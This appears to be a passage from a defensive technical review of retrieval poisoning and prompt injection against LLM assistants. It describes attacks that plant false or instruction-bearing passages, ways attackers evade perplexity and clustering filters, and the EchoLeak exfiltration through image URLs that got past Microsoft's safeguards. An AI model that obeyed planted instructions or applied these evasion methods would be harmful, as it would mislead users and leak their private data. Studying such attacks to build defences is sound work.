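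p ∈ Topₖ(q, D ∪ Γ)

LLM(q, p) = r

The first line is the retrieval condition. The second is the generation condition, which requires the model to give the false answer when p is the only passage it reads. In practice the model reads other passages too, so meeting both conditions makes the attack likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee it.

Zou and colleagues tested passages designed to meet only one condition. They used Natural Questions, a public set of questions with a knowledge base of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages, and planted five passages per question. Passages that only repeated the question filled all of the top five retrieval results, but the attack succeeded just 3% of the time. Passages with only the false information filled about half of the top five results and succeeded 69% of the time. Combining the two raised the success rate to 97%.

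That 97% comes from a severe case in which the retriever returned five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model usually read only poisoned passages. When the retriever returned more than five, true passages filled the remaining places and the attack succeeded less often.

Later models were also vulnerable. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) repeated the attack in *TrustRAG* with five retrieved passages. When they planted five poisoned passages, Llama 3.1 8B gave the attacker's answer to 98% of the questions and GPT-4o to 80%. When they planted one, the rates were 73% and 39%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may behave differently.

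Two benchmarks cover a wider range of attacks. Xu and colleagues describe SafeRAG as inserting noise, conflicting claims, toxic text and denial-of-service content at each stage of the pipeline. RAG Security Bench tests 13 kinds of poisoning against seven defences, in systems that include multi-turn assistants and agents. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that in RAG Security Bench's tests, combinations of defences did better than single ones but still let some attacks through.

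### Looking for unnatural text

An attacker who knows which retriever a system uses can add words that raise a passage's similarity to the question. These words often make little sense, so a filter can look for text with high perplexity. For a passage of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁))

The filter takes each retrieved passage, discards it if its perplexity is above a threshold, and sends the rest to the model.

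Researchers disagree about how well perplexity filtering works against PoisonedRAG. Zou and colleagues found that a threshold low enough to catch most of the poisoned passages would also discard a large share of clean text. Zhou and colleagues also found considerable overlap between the perplexity of poisoned and clean text. But in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) reported that a perplexity filter removed at least 99.6% of the poisoned passages and barely affected clean retrieval.

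One possible reason is that they tested different text. Kim, Kim and colleagues used passages with words chosen to manipulate the retriever, while the simplest form of PoisonedRAG puts the question in front of a fluent false statement. This can't be the whole explanation, because Zou and colleagues also tested manipulated passages and found them only slightly easier to detect.

The perplexity filter did much worse when the attacker made the text readable. Kim, Kim and colleagues tested it against Adversarial Decoding, an attack that uses a language model to choose words that read naturally and make the passage more likely to be retrieved. The filter removed 55% of these passages on Natural Questions, 62% on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, and 21% on MS MARCO, which uses web pages.

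Their own method, Gradient-based Masked Token Probability (GMTP), concentrates on the words that give a passage its high rank. For each token t in a retrieved passage d, it measures how strongly the similarity score responds to a small change in the token's vector eₜ:

gₜ = ‖∇ₑₜ sim(q, d)‖

GMTP selects up to ten tokens with the largest values. It hides each one in turn and asks BERT, a small language model trained to fill in missing words, how probable the hidden token is. The average of the five lowest probabilities is the passage's P-score. GMTP discards the passage if

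P-score(d) < 0.1 × (average P-score of known clean passages)

and replaces it with another retrieved passage. On Natural Questions, the P-scores of relevant passages averaged about 29%, which would put the threshold near 3%. The poisoned passages averaged 0.02%.

With the same retriever, GMTP removed at least 99.9% of the poisoned passages in all three attacks tested, including Adversarial Decoding. It cut PoisonedRAG's success rate against a Llama 2 model on Natural Questions from 80% to 3.5%. With no attack, the share of correct answers fell from 59.5% to 56.5%. GMTP reduced performance more on MS MARCO, where a standard measure of ranking quality fell by 23% to 33%, although the share of correct answers fell by no more than six percentage points.

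GMTP needs access to the retriever's internal calculations, which a company that rents its retriever may not have. It also has a more basic limitation, because it assumes the attacker has inserted unnatural words. Kim, Kim and colleagues say that it may miss ordinary false statements or biased articles, which they did not test. They add that an attacker who skips the optimisation can't be sure the retriever will return the passage. That may be little protection for a small knowledge base. If the retailer has only a few pages about returns, almost any paragraph on the subject could rank in the top ten.

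### Looking for passages that resemble one another

Like CleanBase, TrustRAG looks for groups of similar passages, but it searches only the retrieved passages instead of the whole knowledge base. Passages planted for the same question tend to be alike because each has to match the question and support the same answer.

TrustRAG converts the passages into vectors and divides them into two groups with K-means, an algorithm that puts nearby vectors together. It then measures how similar the passages in each group are, using a cosine similarity threshold of 0.85, and how much wording they share, using a ROUGE-L score threshold of 0.25. It removes a group that looks suspiciously uniform and passes on the rest.

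Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant how long they have to return a kettle. The true answer is 30 days. An attacker has planted five near-identical passages that give the period as 7 days, and the retriever returns them with five true passages. The average similarities might be as follows:

- 0.95 between two poisoned passages
- 0.60 between two true passages
- 0.55 between a poisoned passage and a true one

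K-means separates the poisoned passages from the true ones. The poisoned passages have an average similarity of 0.95 and share most of their wording, so TrustRAG removes them. The true passages average 0.60, well below the threshold, so TrustRAG keeps them and the model receives five true passages.

Now suppose the attacker plants a single paragraph, written in the style of the retailer's help pages, and the retriever returns it with nine true passages. Its similarity to each of them is about 0.60, the same as their similarity to one another. K-means still produces two groups, perhaps of four and six. The average similarity within each group is about 0.60, so TrustRAG removes nothing. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would not help, because the filter would then start to remove true passages.

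The experiments show the same weakness. On Natural Questions, clustering detected poisoned passages with an F1 score of 0.975 when the attacker planted five, 0.849 when the attacker planted two, and 0.031 when the attacker planted one. Removing the check for shared wording raised the score for one passage to 0.358, but reduced the share of clean passages the filter kept from 86% to 55%. Clustering also removed 15% of the passages from a clean knowledge base.

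Zhou and colleagues expected clustering to miss single poisoned passages, so they added a second stage. The model generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages, and discards those that conflict or look manipulative. It then chooses whether to rely on that information or the passages. The table shows how often PoisonedRAG succeeded on Natural Questions.

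| Model | Passages planted | No defence | Clustering only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 5 | 88% | 3% | 1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1 | 51% | 40% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 80% | 6% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 39% | 35% | 4% |

The second stage provides most of the protection against a single poisoned passage, but it depends on the model being able to answer the question from its training. Llama 3.1 answered 70% of these questions correctly without retrieval. With both stages, it answered 83% correctly even when the attacker had planted enough passages to fill the top five, so most of those answers must have come from its training. A general model lacks information about the retailer's returns policy, which is why the retailer uses retrieval. The second stage would therefore have little to compare the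 passages with.

This dependence may also explain why two studies disagree about TrustRAG's effect on accuracy when there is no attack. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, TrustRAG raised Llama 3.1's accuracy from 71% to 82%. In tests by Kim, Kim and colleagues, who were comparing TrustRAG with their own method, it lowered the accuracy of the older Llama 2 7B from 59.5% to 36%. The older model may have had less useful knowledge to draw on. A company should measure the effect on its own model and questions before it adopts TrustRAG. TrustRAG also takes about twice as long as ordinary RAG.

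RAGDefender avoids extra calls to a language model. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, designed it to estimate how many of the k retrieved passages are poisoned and then remove that number. For questions that a single passage can answer, it divides the passages into two groups and picks out the most distinctive terms. It then counts how many passages contain more than half of those terms. If this count is c and the smaller group has m members, the estimated number of poisoned passages is

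N = m if c ≤ k/2, and N = k − m otherwise

RAGDefender then finds the N(N − 1)/2 most similar pairs of passages, or one pair if N is 1. It removes the N passages that appear in those pairs most often and with the highest similarity. For questions that need several passages, it estimates N by counting the passages whose average and median similarity to the others are unusually high.

With five poisoned passages about kettles, both groups have five members, so N is 5. The ten most similar pairs are the ten pairs among the poisoned passages, and RAGDefender removes all five passages.

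RAGDefender could make things worse when there is only one poisoned passage and it is fluent. The smaller group always has at least one member, so by this formula N, the number of passages removed, can't be zero. If the groups have four and six members and the distinctive terms are not widespread, RAGDefender removes the four passages that most resemble others. Those are probably true pages that repeat the same policy, and the poisoned passage may well stay.

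The published results come from the kind of attack that suits this method. When poisoned passages outnumbered legitimate ones by four to one on Natural Questions, RAGDefender cut the attack's success rate against Google's Gemini from 89% to 2%. With RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each passage separately, the rate was 69%. RAGDefender was also about 12 times faster than RobustRAG. Kim, Lee and Koo assumed that retrieval would always return at least one legitimate passage. Without one, even a perfect filter would leave the model with no passages to answer from.

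### Testing why a passage ranks highly

A filter can also test whether a passage would still rank highly if part of it were missing. In Xu and colleagues' summary, *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) uses partitioning and masking to test this sensitivity. The basic idea of masking is to hide a piece of text t and measure the change in similarity:

drop(t) = sim(q, d) − sim(q, d without t)

A large drop suggests that the passage ranks highly because of that piece. Partitioning the document could separate a copied question from the false statement that follows it. The part with the question would still rank highly but contain no answer, and the false statement would have to rank without the question.

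The experiments in *PoisonedRAG* give a rough idea of how much this could achieve. A defence that perfectly separated the copied question from the false statement would leave only the statement. On their own, the false statements succeeded 69% of the time on Natural Questions and 57% on MS MARCO, compared with 97% and 91% for the full attack. On HotpotQA they succeeded every time, because they were already similar enough to the questions. Testing a passage's rank can therefore remove an artificial advantage, but it can't remove a false passage that really is about the question.

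Rewording the customer's question before searching relies on a similar idea, since a poisoned passage that copies the original question will no longer match the search exactly. Zou and colleagues found that this lowered the attack's success rate only from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions.

*RevPRAG* (2024) uses the model's activations, rather than the text, to detect whether poisoned passages have affected an answer. This could in principle work on a fluent passage, because it doesn't require the text to look strange. But like the probes used to detect backdoors, it needs access to the model's activations and may flag unusual but harmless inputs. Even if it correctly flags an answer, the retailer still has to find the passage responsible, using a tracing method such as RAGForensics.

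### Attackers who adapt to the filter

Most results so far come from attacks that predate the filter being tested. Xu and colleagues found that few developers of RAG defences test against adaptive attackers. They name RobustRAG and RAGShield as notable exceptions, but neither is among the filters described above.

The difference between fixed and adaptive attacks is clearest with perplexity filters, which an attacker can try to avoid by making the text readable, as Adversarial Decoding does. GMTP still caught this attack, but the attack was not designed to raise GMTP's P-score. An attacker who knew about GMTP could add that score to the optimisation goals, or write an ordinary false statement with no optimised words.

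To test TrustRAG, Zhou and colleagues varied the meaning, reasoning and style of the poisoned passages so that they would cluster less tightly. With both stages in place, the attack succeeded against Mistral Nemo between 1% and 9% of the time. This is encouraging, but the test mainly challenged the clustering. The model could still use well-known facts from its training, so the result is little evidence of how the defense would perform on a question that only the retailer's documents can answer.

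*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one passage per question, which leaves no group of poisoned passages for clustering to detect, and still reports better results than earlier attacks. *DenialRAG* (2026) also uses a single document, and includes text that denies what the model learned in training. This text could weaken the evidence that TrustRAG's second stage uses.

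Attackers can also adapt simply by rewording their poisoned passages. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tests a filter called RAGuard on passages that GPT-4 or human writers had reworded to look harmless. The retailer should run similar tests on its own documents, because poisoned passages are harder to detect in some subjects than in others. *Semantic Chameleon* notes that a perplexity filter had limited effect on technical material, where clean text may also contain rare words and product codes.

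Xu and colleagues call the underlying problem a "signal mismatch", in which filters look for text that is unusual or poorly supported while attackers increasingly write passages that are fluent and fit the knowledge base. They recommend relying more on provenance, on patterns across many questions, and on whether a passage changed the answer. Removing one passage at a time and asking the question again would test each passage's influence, but ten passages would require ten more answers from the model. The test would also flag a true passage that is the only source of the correct answer.

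Even an accurate attack success rate can hide harm that a filter causes. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, compared answers to the same questions with clean and poisoned knowledge bases, and with and without each defence. They found that defences prevented some attacks but also led to the attacker's answer on some questions where it had not appeared without the defence. For example, if a filter lowers the number of successful attacks from 40 to 10 in 100 questions, it may have stopped 35 and caused 5 new ones. A filter could cause new ones by removing true passages that had outweighed the poisoned ones.

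Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply, and the results were usually close to human judgements. However, this method would also count a reply that mentions the 7-day period only to reject it. Dahal and Xiong therefore used a language model to judge whether each reply endorsed the false answer, and found that the criterion used to count successes could change which defence ranked best.

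## Answering when some retrieved passages are false

Filters often miss a fluent false passage, especially when the attacker plants only one. Other defences limit how much false passages can change the answer once they reach the model. These defences work without identifying the false passages, but only if there are enough true ones to outweigh them.

### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary RAG, the model reads all the retrieved passages together, so an instruction in one passage can make it ignore the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer the question separately for each passage, seeing only that passage. If the passage doesn't help, the model replies "I don't know". A poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer that came from it. The software then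 combines the answers.

For a multiple-choice question, the software can simply count votes. Suppose the retailer's assistant retrieves ten passages about returning a kettle. Seven lead to the answer "30 days", two to "14 days" and one to "I don't know". Let a be the number of votes for the leading answer, b the number for the next, and c the number of passages an attacker can replace. In the worst case, all c of those passages had supported the leader and now support the runner-up. The leader loses c votes and the runner-up gains c, so the result cannot change if

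a − c > b + c

With a = 7 and b = 2, an attacker who replaces two passages can at most narrow the vote to 5–4, so "30 days" still wins. Replacing three can make it 4–5, and the attacker wins. The rule holds for any text the attacker might write, because each passage counts as one vote whatever it contains. Backing a third answer doesn't help the attacker, since it starts with no more votes than the runner-up.

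The retailer sees only the votes cast after any attack, but can use the rule to infer whether the same answer would have won without one. If the count is 7–2 and at most two passages are corrupt, it would have. The retailer cannot confirm that at most two are corrupt, however, and the vote can still produce a wrong answer when none are.

Xiang and colleagues concentrate on an attacker who adds passages instead of replacing them. Adding c passages pushes the c lowest-ranked ones out of the top ten. The leading answer is safe if it is more than c votes ahead among the passages that remain. Suppose the three lowest-ranked passages about the kettle had produced the answers "30 days", "14 days" and "I don't know". Without them the vote is 6–1, and three added passages can narrow it to 6–4 at most. Adding three passages therefore can't change the result, although replacing three might.

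### Combining answers written in free text

Simple voting doesn't work when answers are worded differently but mean the same thing, such as "30 days" and "you have a month". RobustRAG has two ways to combine such answers.

The first extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least

μ = min(αn, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. The model then answers the question from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage. Repeating a word within one answer doesn't raise its count.

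This protection depends on n. If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in two of them to be kept, so a single poisoned passage cannot introduce a new word. If five or fewer produce an answer, μ is at most 1 and every keyword is kept, including the attacker's.

The second method builds the answer one token at a time. The model reads each passage separately and assigns probabilities to the candidates for the next token. The method adds up each candidate's probabilities across the passages and picks the one with the highest total. A single passage can add at most 1 to any total. If the top two totals are too close, the method can instead use the token the model would have chosen without any passages. Xiang and colleagues did not test this method on GPT-3.5 because a hosted model would have needed a separate call for every token from every passage.

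### What the certificates guarantee

Certified accuracy is the share of questions that a system provably answers correctly no matter what an attacker writes in up to a stated number of passages. Xiang and colleagues measured it for one added passage among ten, using web search results and questions about current events from the RealtimeQA dataset. Their 2024 results were 69–71% on multiple-choice questions and 31–38% when the model had to write its own answer.

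Part of the gap exists because it is hard to prove anything about free text. An attacker who controls one passage can decide whether borderline keywords reach the final list, so the proof has to check the model's answer for every combination of them. Sixteen borderline keywords give 65,536 combinations. When a question had more than 15, the researchers stopped and counted it as unprotected.

Measured accuracy was much higher than certified accuracy. Under two known attacks, prompt injection and PoisonedRAG, the keyword method answered 72% of the open questions correctly with Mistral 7B and 64% with Llama 2 7B. The attacks succeeded on 11–15% of questions, down from 66–97% without a defence. An attack designed against RobustRAG might reduce accuracy further, but not below the certified figure if it added only one passage.

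The guarantee weakens quickly against stronger attackers. When the attacker could replace a passage instead of adding one, Mistral's certified accuracy fell from 71% to 59% on multiple-choice questions and from 38% to 28% on open ones. It stayed above 50% on multiple-choice questions with three added passages, but was zero with five out of ten.

RobustRAG took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG. Ten separate answers don't take ten times as long, because the model reads only one short passage for each. Long answers lose more quality than short ones. When Mistral wrote biographies, the average score from a judging model fell from 78 out of 100 with ordinary RAG to 65 with the keyword method and 71 with the token method.

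Putting several passages in each group can recover some of the lost quality. In one test, using groups of three eliminated a seven-point loss of accuracy. But ten passages then form only four groups, so each corrupted group has more influence.

### Keeping the largest consistent set

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also generates a separate answer from each passage and drops the passages that lead to "I don't know", but it doesn't reduce the answers to keywords. A small model trained to recognise contradictions then compares every pair of answers. The software finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, and the main model reads those passages in full to write the final answer.

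If two sets are equally large, ReliabilityRAG chooses the one with higher-ranked passages. For example, if the first, third and fourth passages give 30 days and the second, fifth and sixth give 7 days, it would choose the 30-day set because that set contains the top passage. If the attacker had written the top passage, the same rule would choose the set with the false answer.

With ten passages, the software has at most 1,024 sets to check, which takes a few milliseconds. With 50 there are far too many, so it draws 20 samples of two passages each, favouring higher-ranked ones. It gets an answer from each sample and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. If poisoned passages have 10% of the total weight, a sample is clean with probability 0.9² = 0.81. Shen and colleagues calculate that there is then at least a 97.9% chance that half or more of the 20 samples are clean.

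They compared their method with RobustRAG's keyword version and with *Astute RAG* (2024), which reconciles the passages with the model's own knowledge. The table shows the share of RealtimeQA questions answered correctly when one of ten passages contained an injected instruction.

| Model | Method | No attack | Attack in top passage | Attack in tenth passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Ordinary RAG | 64% | 48% | 13% |
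| Llama 3.2 3B | Astute RAG | 66% | 3% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RobustRAG | 65% | 61% | 60% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 66% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ordinary RAG | 77% | 49% | 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Astute RAG | 60% | 45% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |

ReliabilityRAG did best under attack and lost almost no accuracy without one. With GPT-4o-mini, it scored 80 out of 100 on biographies, compared with 61 for RobustRAG. But these figures come from one fixed attack, so they don't show that ReliabilityRAG improves on RobustRAG's certified accuracy of 31–38%. Xu and colleagues warn more generally against ranking certified accuracy and attack success rates from different studies together.

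ReliabilityRAG also has guarantees, but they depend on the contradiction checker. If the checker is perfect, the honest answers all agree and honest passages are in the majority, the method selects exactly the honest passages. A second proof allows for checker errors and shows that the chance of selecting a malicious passage shrinks rapidly as the number of passages grows, provided that at most a fifth are malicious and the checker is accurate enough.

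That last condition becomes stricter as the number of honest passages, m, grows. The rate at which the checker wrongly reports a contradiction between honest answers must be below 1/(2m), which is about 6% for eight passages and about 1% for 40. The proof also assumes that the checker's errors are independent, which seems unlikely when many passages share the same wording.

One of the researchers' tests suggests the checker accounts for only part of the benefit. They reversed each verdict with 50% probability, making the verdicts random. With the attack in the tenth passage, Mistral 7B still answered 51% of questions correctly, compared with 60% when the checker worked normally and 12% with no defence. Some of the protection probably comes from giving the model fewer passages, since this often removes the malicious one by chance.

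The final step also has a weakness that RobustRAG doesn't, because the model reads the selected passages together. A passage that seems harmless alone could mislead the model when read beside others. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover this, but they tested an attack that presents the true and false answers as alternatives to avoid a contradiction. When the malicious passage ranked first, the attack raised the share of questions on which it was selected from 61% to 72%. Accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually chose the true answer.

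With Mistral and ten passages, a typical question took 0.61 seconds instead of 0.17. With 50 passages, it took 1.32 seconds instead of 0.25. Producing the separate answers took much of the extra time.

### Giving some sources more weight

The two research groups disagree about whether a passage's rank is evidence that it is reliable. Shen and colleagues argue that a top position is hard to obtain because search engines have fought manipulation for more than two decades. Xiang and colleagues don't rely on rank because attackers can manipulate it.

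Whether to trust rank depends on the retriever. The retailer's retriever ranks passages by similarity to the question, so trusting rank would help an attacker who copies the question into a passage. In one test of ReliabilityRAG with 50 passages, an attack succeeded about 22% of the time when the malicious passage ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. Shen and colleagues suggest that companies could use other signals for internal documents, such as the author's seniority or the date of the last update.

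RA-RAG gives weight to sources instead of ranks. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, divide the knowledge base by source and get one answer from each. If vᵢ is the weight of source i, the winning answer is the one with the highest

score(u) = sum of vᵢ over all sources i that give answer u

To set the weights, RA-RAG runs a series of test questions through every source and treats the majority answer to each as correct. It calculates the share wᵢ of a source's answers that match the majority and sets vᵢ = Nwᵢ − 1, where N is the number of sources. It then repeats the vote with the new weights until the weights stop changing. With five sources, one that matches 90% of the time has a weight of 3.5 and one that matches 50% of the time has a weight of 1.5, so a single reliable source can outvote two poor ones by 3.5 to 3.

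RA-RAG queries sources from most to least reliable and stops once it has a set number of relevant answers, because querying every source would be slow if there were hundreds.

Hwang and colleagues report that RA-RAG consistently beat equal voting, ordinary RAG and RobustRAG when sources differed in reliability. However, the sources were simulated, and each was accurate with a fixed probability. A real attacker could get a high weight by publishing accurate information about everything except one product, then use that weight to mislead users about that product. Shen and colleagues note the lack of evidence that RA-RAG withstands deliberate attacks.

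The method also assumes that errors in different sources are independent. Because the first vote gives every source equal weight, several sources that contain the same copied false claims can make one another look reliable and an accurate source look unreliable. For questions about its own policies, the retailer can avoid this problem by using its provenance records to exclude customer uploads.

### Falling back on the model's own knowledge

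Astute RAG looks for independent evidence in what the model learned during training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes its three stages. The model first writes passages from memory, without seeing any documents. It then combines these with the retrieved passages, labels the origin of each, looks for agreement and conflict, and removes unreliable material, repeating this step if necessary. Finally, it writes one answer for each group of consistent passages and chooses the most reliable answer.

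Astute RAG is designed to cope with poor retrieval, not injected instructions. With Llama 3.2 3B, an injected instruction in the top passage cut its accuracy from 66% to 3%, while a false statement in the same position left it at 36%. This is probably because the model reads all the passages together while sorting them, so a command in one can control the sorting. The extra stages also require more model calls per question.

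Astute RAG, like TrustRAG's second stage, depends on what the model learned about the subject in training. Without retrieval, Mistral 7B correctly answered 30% of Xiang and colleagues' sample of Natural Questions, but only 8% of the RealtimeQA questions.

### When few true passages exist

All the voting methods require useful honest passages to outnumber malicious ones. Irrelevant passages don't count towards this majority, and most retrieved passages may be irrelevant. Shen and colleagues found the correct answer word for word in only 26% of the passages for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA, another question set. If perhaps two or three passages out of ten contain the correct answer, an attacker needs only three or four malicious passages to outnumber them.

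If only two passages in the knowledge base give the 30-day return period, the retriever fills the other eight places with general material about kettles, which leads the model to answer "I don't know". If the attacker adds passages that displace only this general material, the vote changes as follows.

| False passages added | Votes for 30 days | Votes for 7 days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | True answer wins |
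| 2 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | False answer wins |
| 5 | 2 | 5 | False answer wins |

Retrieving 50 passages instead of 10 would not help, because there are no more true ones to find, and it could let in more false ones. This also explains RobustRAG's poor result in the RAGDefender tests, where most of the passages were poisoned.

Published results with several malicious passages can look better than a small company should expect. For example, Shen and colleagues replaced every irrelevant passage with a paraphrase of a relevant one before testing such attacks. Even then, when four of ten passages were malicious, ReliabilityRAG answered about 52% of RealtimeQA questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%.

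Repeating the retailer's policy on more pages would add votes but not independent evidence. If an employee types 60 instead of 30 and a model then writes two FAQ entries from that page, the mistake gets three votes. After a policy change, forgotten copies of the old rule can likewise outvote the one new page, even with no attacker involved. Counting one vote per source would prevent this and also stop a customer from gaining votes by uploading the same false claim five times from one account.

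Following the majority of passages can also discard a correct answer that few passages support. If most products have a 30-day return period but kettles have 14 days, a system asked about kettles may answer 30 days because more pages give that figure. Shen and colleagues suggest that when more than one answer has strong support, a system could present several consistent answers or ask the user to clarify.

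### Questions that need several passages

A customer who asks "Can I still return my kettle?" needs an answer that combines the purchase date on a receipt with the return period on a policy page. Neither passage is enough alone, so a model that reads each one separately should answer "I don't know" both times. A poisoned passage that says the customer can't return the kettle might then supply the only vote.

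Grouping the passages in pairs helps only if the receipt and the policy happen to be in the same pair, and it cuts the number of votes from ten to five. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that don't require combining passages. They suggest breaking a complex question into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each.

For the kettle, the simpler questions would be how long the return period is and when the customer bought it. Several pages might give the return period, but only one receipt, uploaded by the customer, gives the purchase date. Voting can't protect a fact that has a single source, so the retailer should take the purchase date from its own order records instead.

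## Limiting what a deceived model can do

Filters and voting reduce the chance that a false passage or hidden instruction will mislead the retailer's assistant, but they can't eliminate it. The retailer also controls the software that carries out the assistant's tool requests, and can use it to limit the damage when the model is wrong.

OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, opens its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* with the principle that developers should build the system around a model so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. The list's leaders tell developers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled", in a passage quoted in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

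The list ranks ten risks in this order: prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain weaknesses, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption of computing resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as system prompts, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper handling of the model's output. Excessive agency means giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. Excessive agency rose from sixth place in the previous edition to third.

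Practitioners' votes carried three quarters of the weight in OWASP's ranking, and recorded incidents carried the rest. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports OWASP's explanation that companies work hard to stop it, so few successful attacks become public. That is plausible, but the incident count would also be low if few attackers had tried it.

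### Making deception rarer

Many defences against prompt injection try to make the model harder to fool. The simplest of these defences change the prompt. Delimiters mark where untrusted text begins and ends, and spotlighting marks or encodes the text itself to make its origin clearer to the model. A developer can also repeat the user's request after the untrusted text.

Training can reinforce the distinction between instructions and data. StruQ, short for "structured queries", puts them in separate sections marked by reserved tokens and deletes any copies of those tokens from the data. It then fine-tunes the model on examples where the data section contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. SecAlign trains the model on prompts that contain an injected instruction. Each prompt has a preferred answer that does what the user asked and a rejected answer that obeys the injection,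 and training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Detectors look for injected instructions before the agent acts on them. *PromptArmor* (2025) tested an LLM as a detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and messaging systems. AgentDojo plants instructions in data the agent may retrieve, such as an email from an unknown sender. It then checks the system's final state to see whether the agent completed the user's task, the attacker's task or both.

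Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 54.5% of the time. Repeating the user's request cut this to 29.9% and helped the agent complete more user tasks. The detector, running on GPT-4.1, cut the success rate to 0%. That result covers only the attacks in the test, and an adaptive attacker could look for wording that the detector misses. All these methods rely on a model to interpret hostile text correctly, so none can guarantee that an attack will fail.

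### Fewer permissions and a person's approval

Least privilege restricts an agent even when it has misread the text. OWASP recommends giving an agent fewer tools, limiting what each tool does, and reducing each tool's permissions. The retailer could replace its general email tool with one that fills in a fixed template and sends it to the address on the customer's account. An attacker who took complete control of the model could then send a customer an unwanted message, but could not email private files to a stranger.

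The refund tool should take the customer's identity from the login session, because an injected instruction can change any value the model supplies. It should return money only to the original payment method. It needs a limit on total refunds as well as on each one, or an attacker could repeat a small refund many times. If the tool allows at most $50 per customer per month without review, an attacker with 20 accounts can take no more than $1,000 a month, even if every attack on the model succeeds.

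Credentials for these tools belong in the framework, not the prompt. SC Media reports that OWASP tells developers to assume users can discover hidden prompts and to keep passwords and access tokens out of them.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes an extreme version of least privilege called the action selector. The model chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order, and never sees the results. Text in the results therefore can't affect what the model does next. But the model also can't explain the order to the customer, which limits this design to simple requests.

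The framework can ask a person to approve actions that are useful but risky. This works only if the person checks carefully, and *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* warns that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. The retailer should therefore reserve approval for a few cases, such as large refunds and changes to payment details. The approval screen should show the exact order, amount and recipient, because a deceived model's summary may repeat the attacker's false claims.

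### Closing the ways out

In 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for the model. If the employee later asked a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents and put private information into the address of an image in its reply. The employee's browser would load the image automatically, sending the information to the attacker.

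Microsoft already had a classifier for injected instructions, a filter for external links and a list of approved sites that the page could load images from. The researchers got past all three, and they bypassed the list by routing the request through a Microsoft service that was on it. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers.

Blocking the outbound channel would have stopped EchoLeak. If the interface had blocked any image whose address came from the model, the private information would have stayed in the employee's window, even with Copilot fully deceived. Requiring approval for tool calls would not have helped, because displaying a reply doesn't normally count as a tool call. Nor would a fixed plan, because the attack only needed Copilot to search the mailbox and write an answer, which the employee had asked it to do.

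The 2026 OWASP list now covers interfaces that automatically fetch items named in a model's output. The retailer can avoid the problem by having the model choose a help page by ID and ordinary code insert the address. This also protects customers who click on links.

Tools that only read can leak data too. A web search sends its query to an outside server, so a deceived agent could put a customer's details in the query. The retailer could remove web access from any conversation that involves private files, or allow only requests that go to a few approved addresses and contain no private data.

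### Choosing actions before reading untrusted text

Another way to contain an attack is to choose the agent's tools before it reads any untrusted text. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls from the user's request alone. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to read the delivery notes for an order and email a summary to the customer. The plan contains one call to read the notes and one to send the email. An instruction in the notes can't add a refund to this plan, but it can still change the text of the email.

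The dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, protects the planning model further by keeping it from reading the notes at all. The planning model, called the privileged LLM, can call tools. When the task requires reading untrusted text, it sends the text by reference to a quarantined LLM, which has no tools. The result goes into a variable, such as $SUMMARY, and the privileged LLM receives only the variable's name. Ordinary software inserts the contents when a tool needs them.

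A simpler version, called map-reduce, gives each document to a separate quarantined model and limits the answer to something like yes or no. If the documents are receipts, a malicious one can falsify the answer about itself but can't affect how the others are read. RobustRAG isolates retrieved passages in a similar way.

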